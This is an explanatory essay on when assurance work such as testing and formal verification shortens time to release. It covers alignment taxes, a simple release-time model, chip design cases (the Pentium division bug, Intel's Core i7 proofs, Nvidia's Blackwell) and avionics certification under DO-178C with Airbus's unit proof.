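# When assurance techniques speed up deployment instead of slowing it

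## What assurance is and when it saves time

Assurance is the work of producing evidence that a system behaves as it should, and also the evidence itself. It includes tests, inspections, simulations, audits and mathematical proofs. Chip makers, aircraft suppliers, software firms and AI model developers do this work before they release a product. Managers of late projects often shorten it because the product already looks finished but earns nothing until it is released.

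Some firms report that they release sooner because they check more. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) describes how Amazon's cloud computing business moved over fifteen years from simple tests of small pieces of code to mathematical models, simulated breakdowns and proofs. Brooker and Desai credit the change with faster development and cheaper services as well as fewer bugs. But they are writing about their own employer and don't compare heavily checked projects with lightly checked ones, so the size of the effect remains uncertain. More checking can save time because a defect that reaches the released product, which engineers call an escape, still needs fixing, and the fix can take longer than the missing check would have.

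### The vocabulary

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, and its meaning varies by field. For AI, the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. Engineers use a narrower definition, given in ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an international standard for the field's vocabulary. It defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" that a claim holds or will hold. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a well-defined property under stated conditions. "This lift is safe" is too vague to count as a claim, but "The doors never open while the car is moving, at any load up to 800 kilograms" is specific enough.

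That sentence about the doors could be one line of a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Verification means checking that the lift meets its specification, for instance by running it between floors and watching the doors. Validation means checking that the specification describes what users and the world need. If the specification requires the doors to close after three seconds, and they do, the lift passes verification, but the specification fails validation because the doors can trap a passenger in a wheelchair.

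Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design or program meets its specification for every allowed input. In the lift's case, that means proving that no sequence of button presses can open the doors between floors. Ordinary testing cannot establish that, and *seL4*, a paper on the proof of a small operating-system kernel, shows why with the line of code `if (x < y) z = x/y else z = y/x`, where all three variables are whole numbers. Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and one with x = 8 and y = 16, run every part of the code without error. Yet it divides by zero when x = 0 and y = −1, or when x = −1 and y = 0. Any competent tester would think of those inputs for a single line, but nobody can be sure of having thought of all such inputs for a large program.

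Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development* explains that a proof covers only inputs and environments that meet its assumptions. The developers of the seL4 kernel finished their central proof in 2009 and in more than fifteen years have found no case of the verified code departing from its specification. Over the same period they found small defects in every class of the kernel's unverified code, including the start-up code and the parts that rest on assumptions about the hardware. They also keep testing the verified code, because the proof does not validate the specification and a test can reveal that it is not what they meant.

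An oracle is anything that can automatically check whether an output is correct. For the lift, it could be a short script that reads the log and flags every moment when the doors are open and the speed is not zero. Brooker and Desai recount that Amazon engineers building a database spread over many machines used the older version, which kept everything in one piece, as their oracle. They generated large volumes of random queries, ran them, and compared the new database's answers with those of the older version.

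In AI, an evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, before or after release. For example, a developer might send a model a thousand requests for help with fraud and count how often it complies. A safeguard is a measure around a released model that limits harmful use or behaviour, such as a filter that blocks those requests.

### Three alignment taxes

Alignment is the work of making an AI model pursue what its developers and users intend. It changes the model, while assurance produces evidence about it, but in practice developers do the two together and a release has to wait for both. The extra cost of making a model aligned is called the alignment tax. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, describes a range from "No Tax", where an aligned model loses no performance, to "Max Tax", where it loses all of it and a developer must choose between an unaligned system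 and none.

Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the alignment tax into three kinds. Leike led alignment work at OpenAI and wrote the piece within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022.

The performance tax is the ability a model loses compared with an unaligned version. Leike proposes measuring it in computing power. If the aligned model must produce two answers and keep the better one to match the unaligned model's single answer, the tax is 100%. The development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing and payments to people who rate its answers. Leike's rough guess was that the development tax for InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost.

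The time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has learned from a mass of text but has had no alignment training, into one aligned well enough to release. Staff first collect prompts and model answers and train the model on them, then collect people's preferences between answers and train on those, and finally have people evaluate the result. For GPT-3 this took OpenAI about nine months. By the time of Leike's post, reusing data and code had cut this to about three months, though Leike warned that the saving would not carry over to models too capable for the same techniques.

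How much a delay matters depends on the competition. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) distinguishes being better, cheaper and earlier, and calls a system "date-competitive" if developers can build it sooner than its rivals or not much later. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, where the first project past some threshold gains a decisive lead, a system that is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer. A delay does less damage in ordinary markets, where Leike argues that each day costs money if customers would have paid to use the unaligned model.

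Leike says only that the performance tax can be negative, because alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores. The time tax can't be negative as Leike defines it, because it measures elapsed time. It could be negative if it instead compared two developers with the same pretrained model, one of whom does the alignment and checking work while the other skips it. The tax would then be the difference between the times at which each has a release that customers can use and that the developer doesn't need to withdraw. It would be negative if the careful developer got there first.

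### A model of release time

Suppose a team spends time D on design and V on checking, then attempts a release. Each attempt fails with probability p, and each failure costs a further time R to diagnose, repair, recheck and try again. R is the redo cost counted in time; the money is extra. The chance of exactly k failures before the first success is p^k × (1 − p), and the average number of failures that follows from this is p/(1 − p). So:

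Expected time to a usable release = D + V + R × p/(1 − p)

The expected number of failed releases before a good one rises steeply with the failure rate, from one when half of a team's releases fail to nine when nine in ten fail.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team can check for three months and face a 0.6 chance of failure at each attempt, or check for five months and lower that chance to 0.4. The longer check reduces the average number of failures before success from 1.5 to about 0.67. Whether it saves time overall depends on how long each failure delays the team.

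| Time lost per failed release (R) | Three months of checks, p = 0.6 | Five months of checks, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | D + 10.5 months | D + 8.3 months |
| 2.4 months | D + 6.6 months | D + 6.6 months |
| 0.1 month (about three days) | D + 3.15 months | D + 5.07 months |

Two more months of checking bring the release forward by a little over two months when failures are slow and expensive to fix, but are almost entirely delay when each failure takes three days to fix. The break-even point is a repair time (R) of 2.4 months per failure, which is the two added months divided by the 0.83 failures they prevent on average.

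More checking eventually stops saving time. If R stays at five months and every further two months of checks lowers p by another 0.2, seven months of checks give D + 8.25, hardly better than five months of checks. Nine months of checks eliminate failures but give D + 9, which is worse.

Steve McConnell's *Software Quality at Top Speed* (1996), a magazine article for programmers, describes a curve of the same shape in real projects. Drawing on the software researcher Capers Jones, McConnell reports that schedules were shortest where teams removed about 95% of defects before release. Most organisations removed well under 95% and were losing time to rework, which typically accounted for 40 to 50% of the total cost of development. Above 95%, in work such as the space shuttle's life-support software, further checking did lengthen the schedule. These figures are old and only show correlations.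 Skilled teams tend to have both fewer defects and shorter schedules, so the curve cannot show how much a given team would gain by checking more.

The formula assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next and that attempts are independent, but teams learn from failure. In the extreme case, the first failure teaches the team everything and the second attempt always works. The expected rework is then R × p, and with R at five months the lightly checked project takes D + 6 while the heavily checked one takes D + 7. The lightly checked project is now faster, and the break-even value of R has risen from 2.4 months to 10. The case for heavy checking is therefore strongest where failures tend to repeat, either because repairs introduce new defects or because each attempt uncovers a problem that the previous one had hidden.

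Product development researchers use richer versions of the same idea. Smith and Eppinger (1997), in *A Predictive Model of Sequential Iteration in Engineering Design*, treat a project as a set of tasks, each with a fixed duration and some probability of being repeated. The expected duration is hard to calculate when tasks can repeat within a network of other tasks, and according to *An analytical approach to estimate the expected duration* (2016), most researchers resort to simulation. Thomke and Bell (2001) modelled the tests themselves and found that the best plan balances the rising cost of redesign, the cost of more faithful tests and the correlation between successive tests. Correlation matters because a second test for the same faults adds to V but barely changes p.

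### Four conditions

In general, extra checking makes a release earlier when it adds less time than R multiplied by the fall in p/(1 − p). Two conditions follow from this inequality, and two more follow from the assumptions behind its terms.

For assurance to save time, late failure has to be costly. That cost varies widely between industries and has changed within them. McConnell cites a 1988 estimate that reworking a mistake in the requirements costs 50 to 200 times as much once software is in operation as it would have at the start. At that time, vendors shipped programs on disks. Today a website operator can often undo a bad release within minutes, so a long round of checks before each release may take more time than it saves.

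The checks also have to find the defects that matter. A team can remove hundreds of small faults without changing the odds that the release fails. Brooker and Desai cite a 2014 study of software that runs across many machines, in which 92% of catastrophic failures came from mishandling non-fatal errors. A test suite that exercises only normal operation would have missed nearly all of these failures, however long it ran. McConnell reports that on one IBM project, 7% of the modules contained 57% of the errors, so choosing which modules to check can matter more than checking for longer.

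There must also be a specification, because without one nobody can say what counts as a failure. This condition can be partly met. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, lists the substitutes that testers use. A crash is wrong under almost any specification. Testers can also compare a program's output with that of an earlier version. Sometimes they know how two outputs should relate without knowing either one. For example, adding a filter to a search should never increase the number of results. Where none of this works, people must judge outputs by hand, and V grows with every case they look at. Of the 694 publications on test oracles that Barr and colleagues collected from 1978 to 2012, only 56 dealt with cases where no automatic oracle exists.

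Finally, the firm that pays for the checks has to bear the losses from failure. The inequality uses a single R, but a defect can cause different losses for the developer and for everyone else. Suppose a faulty release loses customers five months of work and takes the developer three days to repair. The longer round of checks is worth it when everyone's time is counted, but a developer counting only its own time will sensibly choose the shorter one. Harm to people other than the developer and its customers is an external cost, which the developer counts only if law, contract or reputation makes it do so.

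### Three routes to an earlier release

In the worked example, assurance saves time by reducing rework. The firm accepts a larger V to get a smaller p. This approach suits industries where a failed attempt means making something physical again. For example, a chip may need a respin, which is another manufacturing run to correct a defect in the last one.

Assurance can also save time where a regulator demands evidence before a product may ship. The firm cannot skip the checking, so it gains time by producing acceptable evidence faster. This lowers V, and p need not change, so the firm can gain time even when failures after release are rare. Customers can impose the same requirement by refusing to buy without evidence. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* relies on a looser form of this argument when it says that assurance can increase confidence in AI systems and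 so support their adoption. That claim is about demand, which can rise without any product arriving sooner, and it comes from a government that wants a national assurance industry to grow.

The remaining way assurance saves time is by making frequent changes safer. When a product is released often, one large effort can shorten every later release. If an automatic checker takes six months to build and saves a week per release, it makes up the time after about 26 releases. That takes half a year for a firm that releases weekly, but more than two decades for one that releases annually. The program that decides who may do what on Amazon's cloud handles a billion requests per second, and the company's engineers spent four years on a formally verified replacement. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* reports that they deployed the replacement in 2024 without incident and can now improve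 it with confidence.

The checks have to keep pace with the changes, though. DORA's *2025 State of AI Assisted Software Development* (2025), from a Google research programme on how teams deliver software, found that adopting AI tools now increases how much software teams deliver but also makes delivery less stable. AI has shortened D for these teams, and DORA attributes the instability to underlying systems that have not yet caught up.

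## Chip design: checking before manufacture to avoid a second production run

A website operator can undo a bad release within minutes, but repairing a serious chip defect after manufacture usually requires another production run, called a respin, which takes months and costs millions of dollars. Extra checking is therefore more likely to save time in chip design than almost anywhere else. Even so, three defects reached manufacture in Intel's largest attempt to replace tests with proofs, and in the latest industry survey only one chip designer in twenty reported a project that needed no respin.

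### From design code to production

Engineers describe a chip in design code, which looks much like a computer program. They call it register-transfer level (RTL) code because it specifies how data moves between the chip's small internal memories (registers) at each tick of its clock.

The team checks this code in simulation before any chip is made. Testers feed inputs to the simulated chip and compare its outputs with those of a reference model, which serves as the oracle. They can't try every input, so they use coverage-driven testing. They list the situations that interest them, such as two simultaneous writes to the same address, and generate random inputs until the simulated chip has been through most of them. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026), an introduction to chip-design software, says that 90% of the test cases go quickly but the last 10% can take weeks of work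 on tests for single situations.

The team then freezes the code. Design software converts it into logic gates, places the gates on the chip and wires them together. After each step, another tool proves that the new version behaves the same as the previous one, so a narrow kind of formal verification is routine in chip projects.

At tape-out, the design team sends the finished layout to the factory. The factory makes a set of masks, the stencils that carry the pattern for each layer of the chip, and uses them to print the circuit on silicon wafers. The designers then test the first samples, known as first silicon, on real circuit boards. If the samples are good enough, volume production starts. Otherwise the designers correct the layout and tape out again, which is called a respin. A project that reaches production without a respin has achieved first-silicon success.

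*Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, a 2009 paper by Intel engineers Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, reports that a new processor design typically involved over 500 engineers and took two to three years. Getting from tape-out to a design fit for production usually took nine to twelve months.

### What a respin costs

Before tape-out, engineers can fix a defect by editing the code and rerunning the tests, but afterwards they need new masks. Wong and colleagues put the price of one advanced mask set at tens of millions of dollars. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published their primer, had earlier estimated that the price rose as circuits shrank, from hundreds of thousands of dollars for the 90- to 45-nanometre generations of chips to more than $1 million at 28 nanometres, more than $10 million at 7 and around $40 million at 3.

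The delay can cost far more than the masks. Wong and colleagues put the factory's part alone at eight to twelve weeks in one passage and three to four months in another. The designers also have to find the fault, correct it and recheck the design. A minor repair changes only the metal wiring and needs light rechecking, while a major one sends the design back through the whole process and usually needs a full new set of masks. Wong and colleagues say that in the market for AI processors, even a three-month delay costs billions of dollars, or roughly a hundred times the price of the masks.

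Faults are also harder to find in a finished chip. In a simulation, engineers can read the value on any wire at any moment, but in the chip they can't read most of these values.

Manufactured chips do have one great advantage over simulation for finding bugs, which is speed. Intel's simulation of the complete Core i7 processor ran at two or three clock cycles per second, while the chip itself ran at 2.66 billion. Simulating one second of the chip's operation would have taken about thirty years. According to Kaivola and colleagues, all the simulation that a large server farm can do before tape-out equals at most a few minutes on one real processor. Emulators, which load the design into arrays of reprogrammable chips, now narrow the gap by running at about 50 million cycles per second.

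This gives firms a reason to send a design to manufacture before they have found every defect. Frank Schirrmeister of Synopsys, a design-software company, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. If a firm is going to make another version anyway, catching one more defect beforehand may not bring the product out sooner, because the next version can fix that defect along with the others. Extra checking saves the most time when it removes a respin from the schedule.

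### The Pentium division bug

The most famous bug to get past Intel's checks cost the company money rather than time. The Pentium processor, released in 1993, used a new and faster method of dividing numbers called SRT division. In school long division, you guess the next digit of the answer, and if the guess is wrong you go back and try again. SRT division allows negative digits, so a later digit can correct a slightly wrong one. If the answer is 29 and the first guess is 3 instead of 2, a following digit of −1 corrects it, because 30 − 1 is 29.

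The Pentium divided in base four and chose each digit of the quotient from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 by looking it up in a table of 2,048 entries. Five entries held 0 instead of 2. Later digits could not correct an error that large, so any division that reached one of those entries gave a wrong result.

Intel blamed a script that dropped the five entries while copying the table into the chip's circuitry. *Intel's $475 million error* disputes this, based on a reconstruction of the table from the transistors visible under a microscope. It finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, all along a boundary that someone at Intel had calculated wrongly. That pattern fits a mathematical mistake better than a copying one.

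Ordinary tests had little chance of finding the fault. A division reached a bad entry only after several unlikely intermediate results in a row, which happened about once in nine billion random divisions. A test of a billion random divisions would have missed the fault about nine times in ten. But the table had only 2,048 entries, and comparing them all with the mathematical limits would have exposed the fault, as long as those limits didn't come from the same faulty calculation as the table.

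Robert Colwell, an architect of Intel's next processor, the Pentium Pro, has told another version. He says the engineers shrank the table shortly before release and had a flawed proof that the change was safe, which the testers trusted, so they tested the change too lightly. *Intel's $475 million error* rejects his story because he also says the Pentium inherited its table from the earlier 486 processor, which did not have one.

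Intel's staff found the Pentium bug in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected later chips. In October Professor Nicely, a mathematician, noticed wrong results in his research on prime numbers. At first Intel would replace a chip only if the customer could convince an Intel engineer that they needed the accuracy, and this policy caused more anger than the bug had. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and a week later Intel offered a replacement to every customer, at a cost of $475 million.

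The harm to users was probably small. Intel estimated that a typical user would encounter the error once every 27,000 years, while IBM, which had a competing processor, said it could happen every few days. *Intel's $475 million error* largely supports Intel's position and identifies only one person, Nicely, who seems to have noticed the bug in actual use.

Colwell thought Intel may even have gained overall, because the affair made the Pentium name famous and showed that the company would stand behind its products. Industry writers took the same view in early 1995 and expected that rivals would have to match Intel's guarantee. A smaller firm might not have survived the expense long enough to benefit. The case is weak evidence about release dates, since the Pentium had already been on sale for more than a year, but it does show that fixing a bug missed before release can cost far more than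 the bug's harm would justify.

After the division bug, Intel found a cheaper way to make some repairs. The Pentium Pro of 1995 had a small memory for corrections to its microcode, the built-in program that controls many of the processor's operations. Intel had added this memory for debugging, then realized it could also use it to repair chips already in customers' computers. The company has since used such patches for problems including the Spectre security flaw. A patch costs far less than a respin, but it cannot repair every fault in the circuitry.

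The Pentium Pro was also the first processor on which Intel made a concerted effort to formally verify floating-point arithmetic. Floating-point numbers are the computer's version of scientific notation, and the faulty divisions used them. Kaivola and colleagues do not mention the division bug in their history of this work, so the link between the bug and the verification effort is an inference from the timing. They do say that projects chose formal verification where an uncaught problem would be visible and costly enough to justify the extra effort, and division was an obvious candidate after 1994.

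### Proofs instead of tests in the Core i7

On the Pentium Pro, formal verification was essentially a one-off research project. Intel made it part of product development with the Pentium 4 and later extended it to nearly all the circuits that carry out calculations in the Core 2.

For most of this time, teams added proofs on top of full testing, and Kaivola and colleagues acknowledge that this achieved little. Diligent testing finds most of the bugs. A little formal verification then finds nothing new, and a thorough effort finds only a few more, so the project spends extra time for a small reduction in risk. Teams also could not easily drop some tests as they added proofs, because coverage-driven testing exercises many known situations in the hope of also hitting ones nobody thought of, and a proof about one part of the design does not replace that search.

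For the Core i7, the team went further and made proofs its main method of checking the execution cluster, one of the core's four main parts. The cluster carries out more than 2,700 distinct microinstructions, the small steps into which the processor breaks each program instruction. The team still used ordinary tests for early basic checks, for a moderate amount of stress testing and as a stopgap where proofs were late, but it dropped coverage-driven testing entirely.

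#### Symbolic simulation

An instruction that combines two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs, or about 1.5 × 10^48. A processor testing 2.66 billion inputs per second, one per clock cycle, would need more than 10^31 years to try them all. Random testing works well for bugs that affect many inputs, but it is likely to miss one that affects very few, such as the Pentium bug.

Symbolic simulation can check a circuit for every possible input in one run. Take a circuit that should output 1 exactly when its two inputs, a and b, differ. An ordinary simulator needs four runs, one for each combination of 0 and 1. A symbolic simulator runs once, with the letters a and b on the input wires instead of numbers. Each gate combines the formulas on its inputs, and the final output might be "(a or b) and not (a and b)". The software then converts this formula and the specification into a standard form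 in which any two formulas that agree on every input look identical. If they match, the circuit is correct in all four cases. For a circuit with 160 input wires, one such run covers all 2^160 input combinations.

The formulas can grow too large for a computer's memory. The engineers proved most of the microinstructions correct in a single run, but they had to split floating-point addition into cases and prove multiplication and division in stages. The software could also replace a wire's value with "unknown" when it did not matter to the result. A proof that succeeds with "unknown" on a wire holds whether the wire carries 0 or 1.

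The behaviour of control logic, which determines what happens when, depends on what the chip has done before, so a proof that starts from an arbitrary state will raise false alarms about states the chip can never reach. The engineers therefore also wrote an invariant by hand, a statement that is true when the chip starts up and that every clock cycle keeps true. Kaivola and colleagues call the skill of finding invariants "something of a black art". The one for the execution cluster had roughly 800 parts.

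#### Effort and results

The project took about twenty person-years. Five to eight people worked on it at any time, which is about the size of a normal testing team for one cluster, or perhaps slightly larger. The team reran some of the proofs on the latest design each night and all of them each week, using a fraction of the computing that a simulation-based suite would have needed. It also automatically checked every assumption behind the proofs during simulations of the whole chip, which exposed many that needed correcting.

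Three defects in the execution cluster still reached the manufactured chip, fewer than in any other cluster. All three needed fixing before the processor could go into production.

One bug involved an instruction that stores a number in memory. The chip signalled an event incorrectly when another unit sent certain 64-bit data representing negative infinity straight to that instruction. The incomplete formal specification had marked the signal as "don't care", so the proof accepted any behaviour.

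Another defect appeared when the two threads, or streams of instructions, running on one core signaled at the same time whether they were in 64-bit mode. The chip recorded one thread's setting for both. The team had not finished verifying that logic when it sent the design to be manufactured.

The remaining escaped bug made the processor report the wrong kind of error for some memory accesses. The execution cluster followed its protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol did not produce the result the processor's architecture required.

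The proofs missed two more bugs, which simulation of the whole chip caught before tape-out. In one case, the design and the formal specification had both inherited the same outdated behaviour from an earlier project, so checking one against the other could not reveal the error. The other bug was in control logic that the team had not yet verified. The proofs missed five bugs in all, three because the specification was wrong and two because the work was unfinished. As with the seL4 kernel, the proofs could not show that the specification was correct.

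#### Did it save time?

Kaivola and colleagues say that the proofs were competitive with testing on time and cost, and at least comparable in quality. They do not say that the Core i7 came out sooner. They report that later projects could repeat the work much more easily, and they hoped those projects would reach a clean design faster. Their evidence suggests that a team can replace most of its tests with proofs at about the same cost and let fewer defects through.

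Even that evidence comes from one project, described by the people who ran it, and other clusters may have been harder to get right. The execution cluster suited the method well because the instructions that programmers use already had two volumes of written specifications, and the team could reuse proofs from earlier processors.

Fewer escapes from one cluster also may not mean fewer respins, because a serious defect anywhere on the chip can force a new version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip has four parts, each with an even chance of being free of serious defects. The whole chip is clean about 6% of the time. Making one part perfect raises this to 12.5%, so seven in eight projects would still face a respin.

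### Why most chips still need a respin

The design-software company Siemens EDA surveyed 604 participants with Wilson Research Group for its *2026 Functional Verification Study*. Of these, 320 worked on chips with a fixed circuit and 284 on FPGAs, which engineers can reprogram after manufacture. In the fixed-circuit group, only 5% reported first-silicon success, meaning the chip didn't need a second production run, down from 14.4% in 2024. Verification took about half of project time, and most projects were behind schedule.

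The chip industry spends half its effort on verification, yet it almost never gets a chip right at the first attempt. The survey does not show whether checking saves time, though, because it does not compare teams that checked more with teams that checked less on similar chips. Difficult chips get more checking and also fail more often, so heavy checking and frequent respins can go together even if every hour of checking helps. The results do show that a large verification budget does not reliably deliver a working chip first time.

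The figures also come from a company, Siemens EDA, that sells verification tools and benefits when customers worry about respins. If all 320 fixed-circuit participants answered the question, 5% is sixteen people. Makers of processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design, were particularly well represented. The company changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the 2024 and 2026 results are comparable with each other but not directly with earlier ones. That weakens the evidence for the longer decline that *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* describes, from around 30% historically to 24% and then 14%, because the last drop coincides with the change.

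Engineers learn from first silicon, so the next version has a much better chance of success than the first version's 5%. A typical chip therefore needs fewer than the nineteen respins that the simple time model would predict from a constant 95% failure rate.

Harry Foster, Siemens EDA's chief verification scientist, says the study does not establish a cause for the decline, but he asks whether the range of things that need checking has grown faster than the traditional definition of verification. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) illustrates this possibility with a chip whose blocks are all correct, whose formal properties all hold, and which boots software in emulation. The finished product can still fail when hardware, firmware, power management and security features interact under real conditions. The Core i7's wrong error report was a small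 example of this, as it arose even though the execution cluster had followed its protocol correctly.

There are also more ordinary explanations. In Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster points to carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that now design their own chips and tend to treat verification as overhead. Matt Graham of Cadence, another design-software company, told Semiconductor Engineering that some firms have gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year without adding staff to match. In the same article, Schirrmeister attributes 70% of respins to design errors caused by changes in the specification.

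The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If teams are inexperienced or overstretched, more of the usual checking should prevent respins and could well save time. If the failures come from interactions that nobody has specified, longer testing of each block only adds delay, and the team first needs a specification for the whole system. Both problems probably exist. The 2026 participants reported that firmware, safety, security and power contributed to respins, which fits a growth in scope. But errors in logic and function, the traditional target of verification, remained a major contributor.

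### A fault outside the logic: Nvidia's Blackwell

Logic checks cannot catch some defects. In August 2024 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI processors, disclosed in a filing with the US financial regulator (*Form 8-K*, 2024) that it had changed a mask for its new Blackwell processor "to improve production yield". Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work well enough to sell.

*Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says* (Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee, 2024) quotes chief executive Jensen Huang as saying that the chip was functional, but that a design flaw caused low yield and was entirely Nvidia's fault. Quartz reported that he had earlier told analysts the repair needed no functional changes.

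If Huang's description is right, simulating or formally verifying the design code would not have caught the flaw. Those methods check whether the logic computes the right results, and Blackwell's logic apparently did. A low yield comes from how the physical design behaves in manufacture. Chip designers use separate checks for this, testing the layout against the factory's rules and modelling heat, voltage and timing. One of these checks might have caught the problem, but Nvidia's filing does not describe the flaw in enough detail to tell. Kaivola and colleagues warned in 2009 that engineers cannot always model electrical and physical effects accurately before manufacture, which is one reason the first manufactured chips still serve as a test of the design.

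Accounts of the delay differ. Gronholt-Pedersen and Mukherjee write that Nvidia had planned to ship Blackwell in the second quarter of 2024. Fortune (2024) describes fourth-quarter shipments as at the late end of the company's announced range. Press reports summarised in CRN's *Nvidia* put the delay at three months or more.

The filing gives a rough idea of the cost. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, fell from 78.4% to 75.1% in one quarter, a difference of just under $1 billion on revenue of $30.0 billion. Nvidia attributed the fall mainly to write-downs of low-yielding Blackwell material and to a higher proportion of new products, so the flaw accounts for only part of it. Nvidia expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in its fourth quarter, which suggests how much each lost quarter was worth. It could keep selling its older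 Hopper processors in the meantime, and its revenue for the quarter was still a record. A start-up with a single chip would have had nothing to sell while it waited for the new masks.

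## Avionics software: replacing required tests with proofs

Unlike a chip company, which decides how much checking to do before tape-out, a company that writes software for airliners must produce a prescribed kind of evidence before the aviation authority will approve an aircraft. To save time, it needs evidence that takes less work to produce. Since late 2011, the industry's standard has let it offer mathematical proofs in place of some tests, and Airbus now does this for most of the code in its new in-house avionics. It is hard to establish how much time this saves, because firms have often praised the method in print but published very few measurements.

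### What the standard demands

The standard is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE publish together. Authorities accept it as one way, but not the only way, to show that airborne software is fit to fly. *DO-178C* (Cofer, 2012), a presentation from the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, explains that authorities examine software only as part of certifying an aircraft and never certify it by itself.

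The evidence they expect depends on how much harm a failure could cause. A safety assessment of the aircraft's systems gives each piece of software a level from A to E.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | Every statement and branch, with each condition shown to affect the outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous: serious injuries | Every statement and branch |
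| C | Major: much smaller safety margins | Every statement |
| D | Minor: a nuisance to the crew | No set amount |
| E | None | No set amount |

Developers start with high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. They then derive low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from them directly. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues report in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that Airbus writes its low-level requirements so that each design element corresponds to one function in the code, usually written in C.

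Testers have to derive every test from a requirement, not from what the code appears to do. They try both normal inputs and abnormal ones, such as a reading outside the sensor's range. Then they measure structural coverage, the share of the code that these tests exercised. If no test reached a line, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, say that verification can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of development, a figure they take from a NASA call for research proposals. Airbus engineers put verification at about 70% of development cost, or a little over twice the cost of everything else. For a complex level A system, *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a software verification tool, cites second-hand figures of more than $25 million in total cost and at least five years of work.

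Much of the labour goes into low-level tests. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (2017) estimates, from its authors' experience, that developing them takes an average of two days per function. A large system has thousands of functions.

### Proofs as evidence

Under the previous version of the standard, DO-178B of 1992, a firm that wanted to replace tests with proofs had to persuade the authority that the proofs were an acceptable alternative. DO-178C came with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, which sets out the requirements for such evidence. A firm can use proofs for a few objectives or as its main evidence for many of them.

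Cofer lists three general conditions. The notation must have a mathematically exact meaning. The method must be sound, meaning it never marks a property as true when it might be false. The firm must state and justify every assumption, such as those about the processor or the range of values a sensor can send.

Structural coverage measures tests and has no meaning for a proof, so DO-333 also replaces it, using four activities. An example from Airbus makes them easier to follow.

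### Unit proof at Airbus

Airbus calls its method unit proof, after the unit tests it replaces. It has used the method since 2002, well before DO-333, and worked out with the authorities how to get it accepted. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof replaced some testing for parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport.

First an engineer writes the low-level requirement as a contract, a formal statement of what a function may assume and what it must deliver. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, in *Formalise to automate*, an Airbus paper from 2018, give a real one. It concerns a hardware device that copies blocks of data without help from the main processor. The function has to report whether a copy has finished. The device shows its state in a status register, in which one bit means "busy" and another means "error". In simplified form the contract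 reads:

```
Read the status register exactly once.
busy = 1                 ->  return BUSY
busy = 0 and error = 1   ->  return ERROR
busy = 0 and error = 0   ->  return OK
```

The first line is needed because the device can change the register at any moment. A function that read the register twice might combine the busy bit from the first read with the error bit from the second.

Next a programmer writes the function in C. Slightly shortened, it looks like this:

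```
status = channel->SR;
if (status & BUSY_BIT)  return BUSY;
if (status & ERROR_BIT) return ERROR;
return OK;
```

The engineer then gives the contract and the function to a proof tool. The tool works backwards from each required result to find what must be true at the start for the function to produce it. For the result BUSY, the busy bit must be 1. The contract requires BUSY in exactly that case, so this part of the proof succeeds, and the tool moves on to the other results.

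Suppose the programmer had checked the error bit before the busy bit. A tester might try "busy", "error" and "neither", and the function would pass all three tests. Those tests would also exercise every statement and branch, so structural coverage would not reveal the missing case. When both bits are 1, the function would return ERROR, but the contract requires BUSY. The proof covers all four combinations of the bits, so it would fail and expose the mistake.

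The last step is to check the compiled code. A test runs the machine code that will fly, so it also checks the compiler, the program that translates C into machine instructions, whereas a proof about the C source does not. Airbus therefore analyses the compiler's output to confirm that what it proved about the source still holds. It has also been moving to CompCert, a compiler with a mathematical proof that its machine code behaves as the C program does. That proof lets engineers safely use the compiler to optimise the code. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) credits CompCert with a 12% improvement in the worst-case running time of some Airbus software. Aerospace Innovations' promotional announcement, *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi Function Computer New Generation*, reports that the compiler has since qualified for use on a computer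 in the ATR 42 and 72 turboprops.

Airbus still needs other methods alongside unit proof. The proofs assume some properties, such as the absence of arithmetic overflow, which Airbus establishes with a separate analyser. Its high-level requirements are in ordinary language, so it still tests the integrated software against them, including its timing. Souyris and colleagues warn that proofs of single functions miss errors caused by wrong assumptions about what a called function does.

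### What replaces structural coverage

In DO-333's first activity, the firm shows that it has proved every requirement in full and justified every assumption behind the proofs. For the status function, one assumption is that the address it receives belongs to a device.

The firm must then show that the requirements are complete, meaning that they specify an output for every input. The two bits have four combinations, and the contract covers each once. If its author had forgotten the last line, the tool would have flagged the gap. But no tool can detect a function that nobody thought to ask for, as Moy and Ledinot point out.

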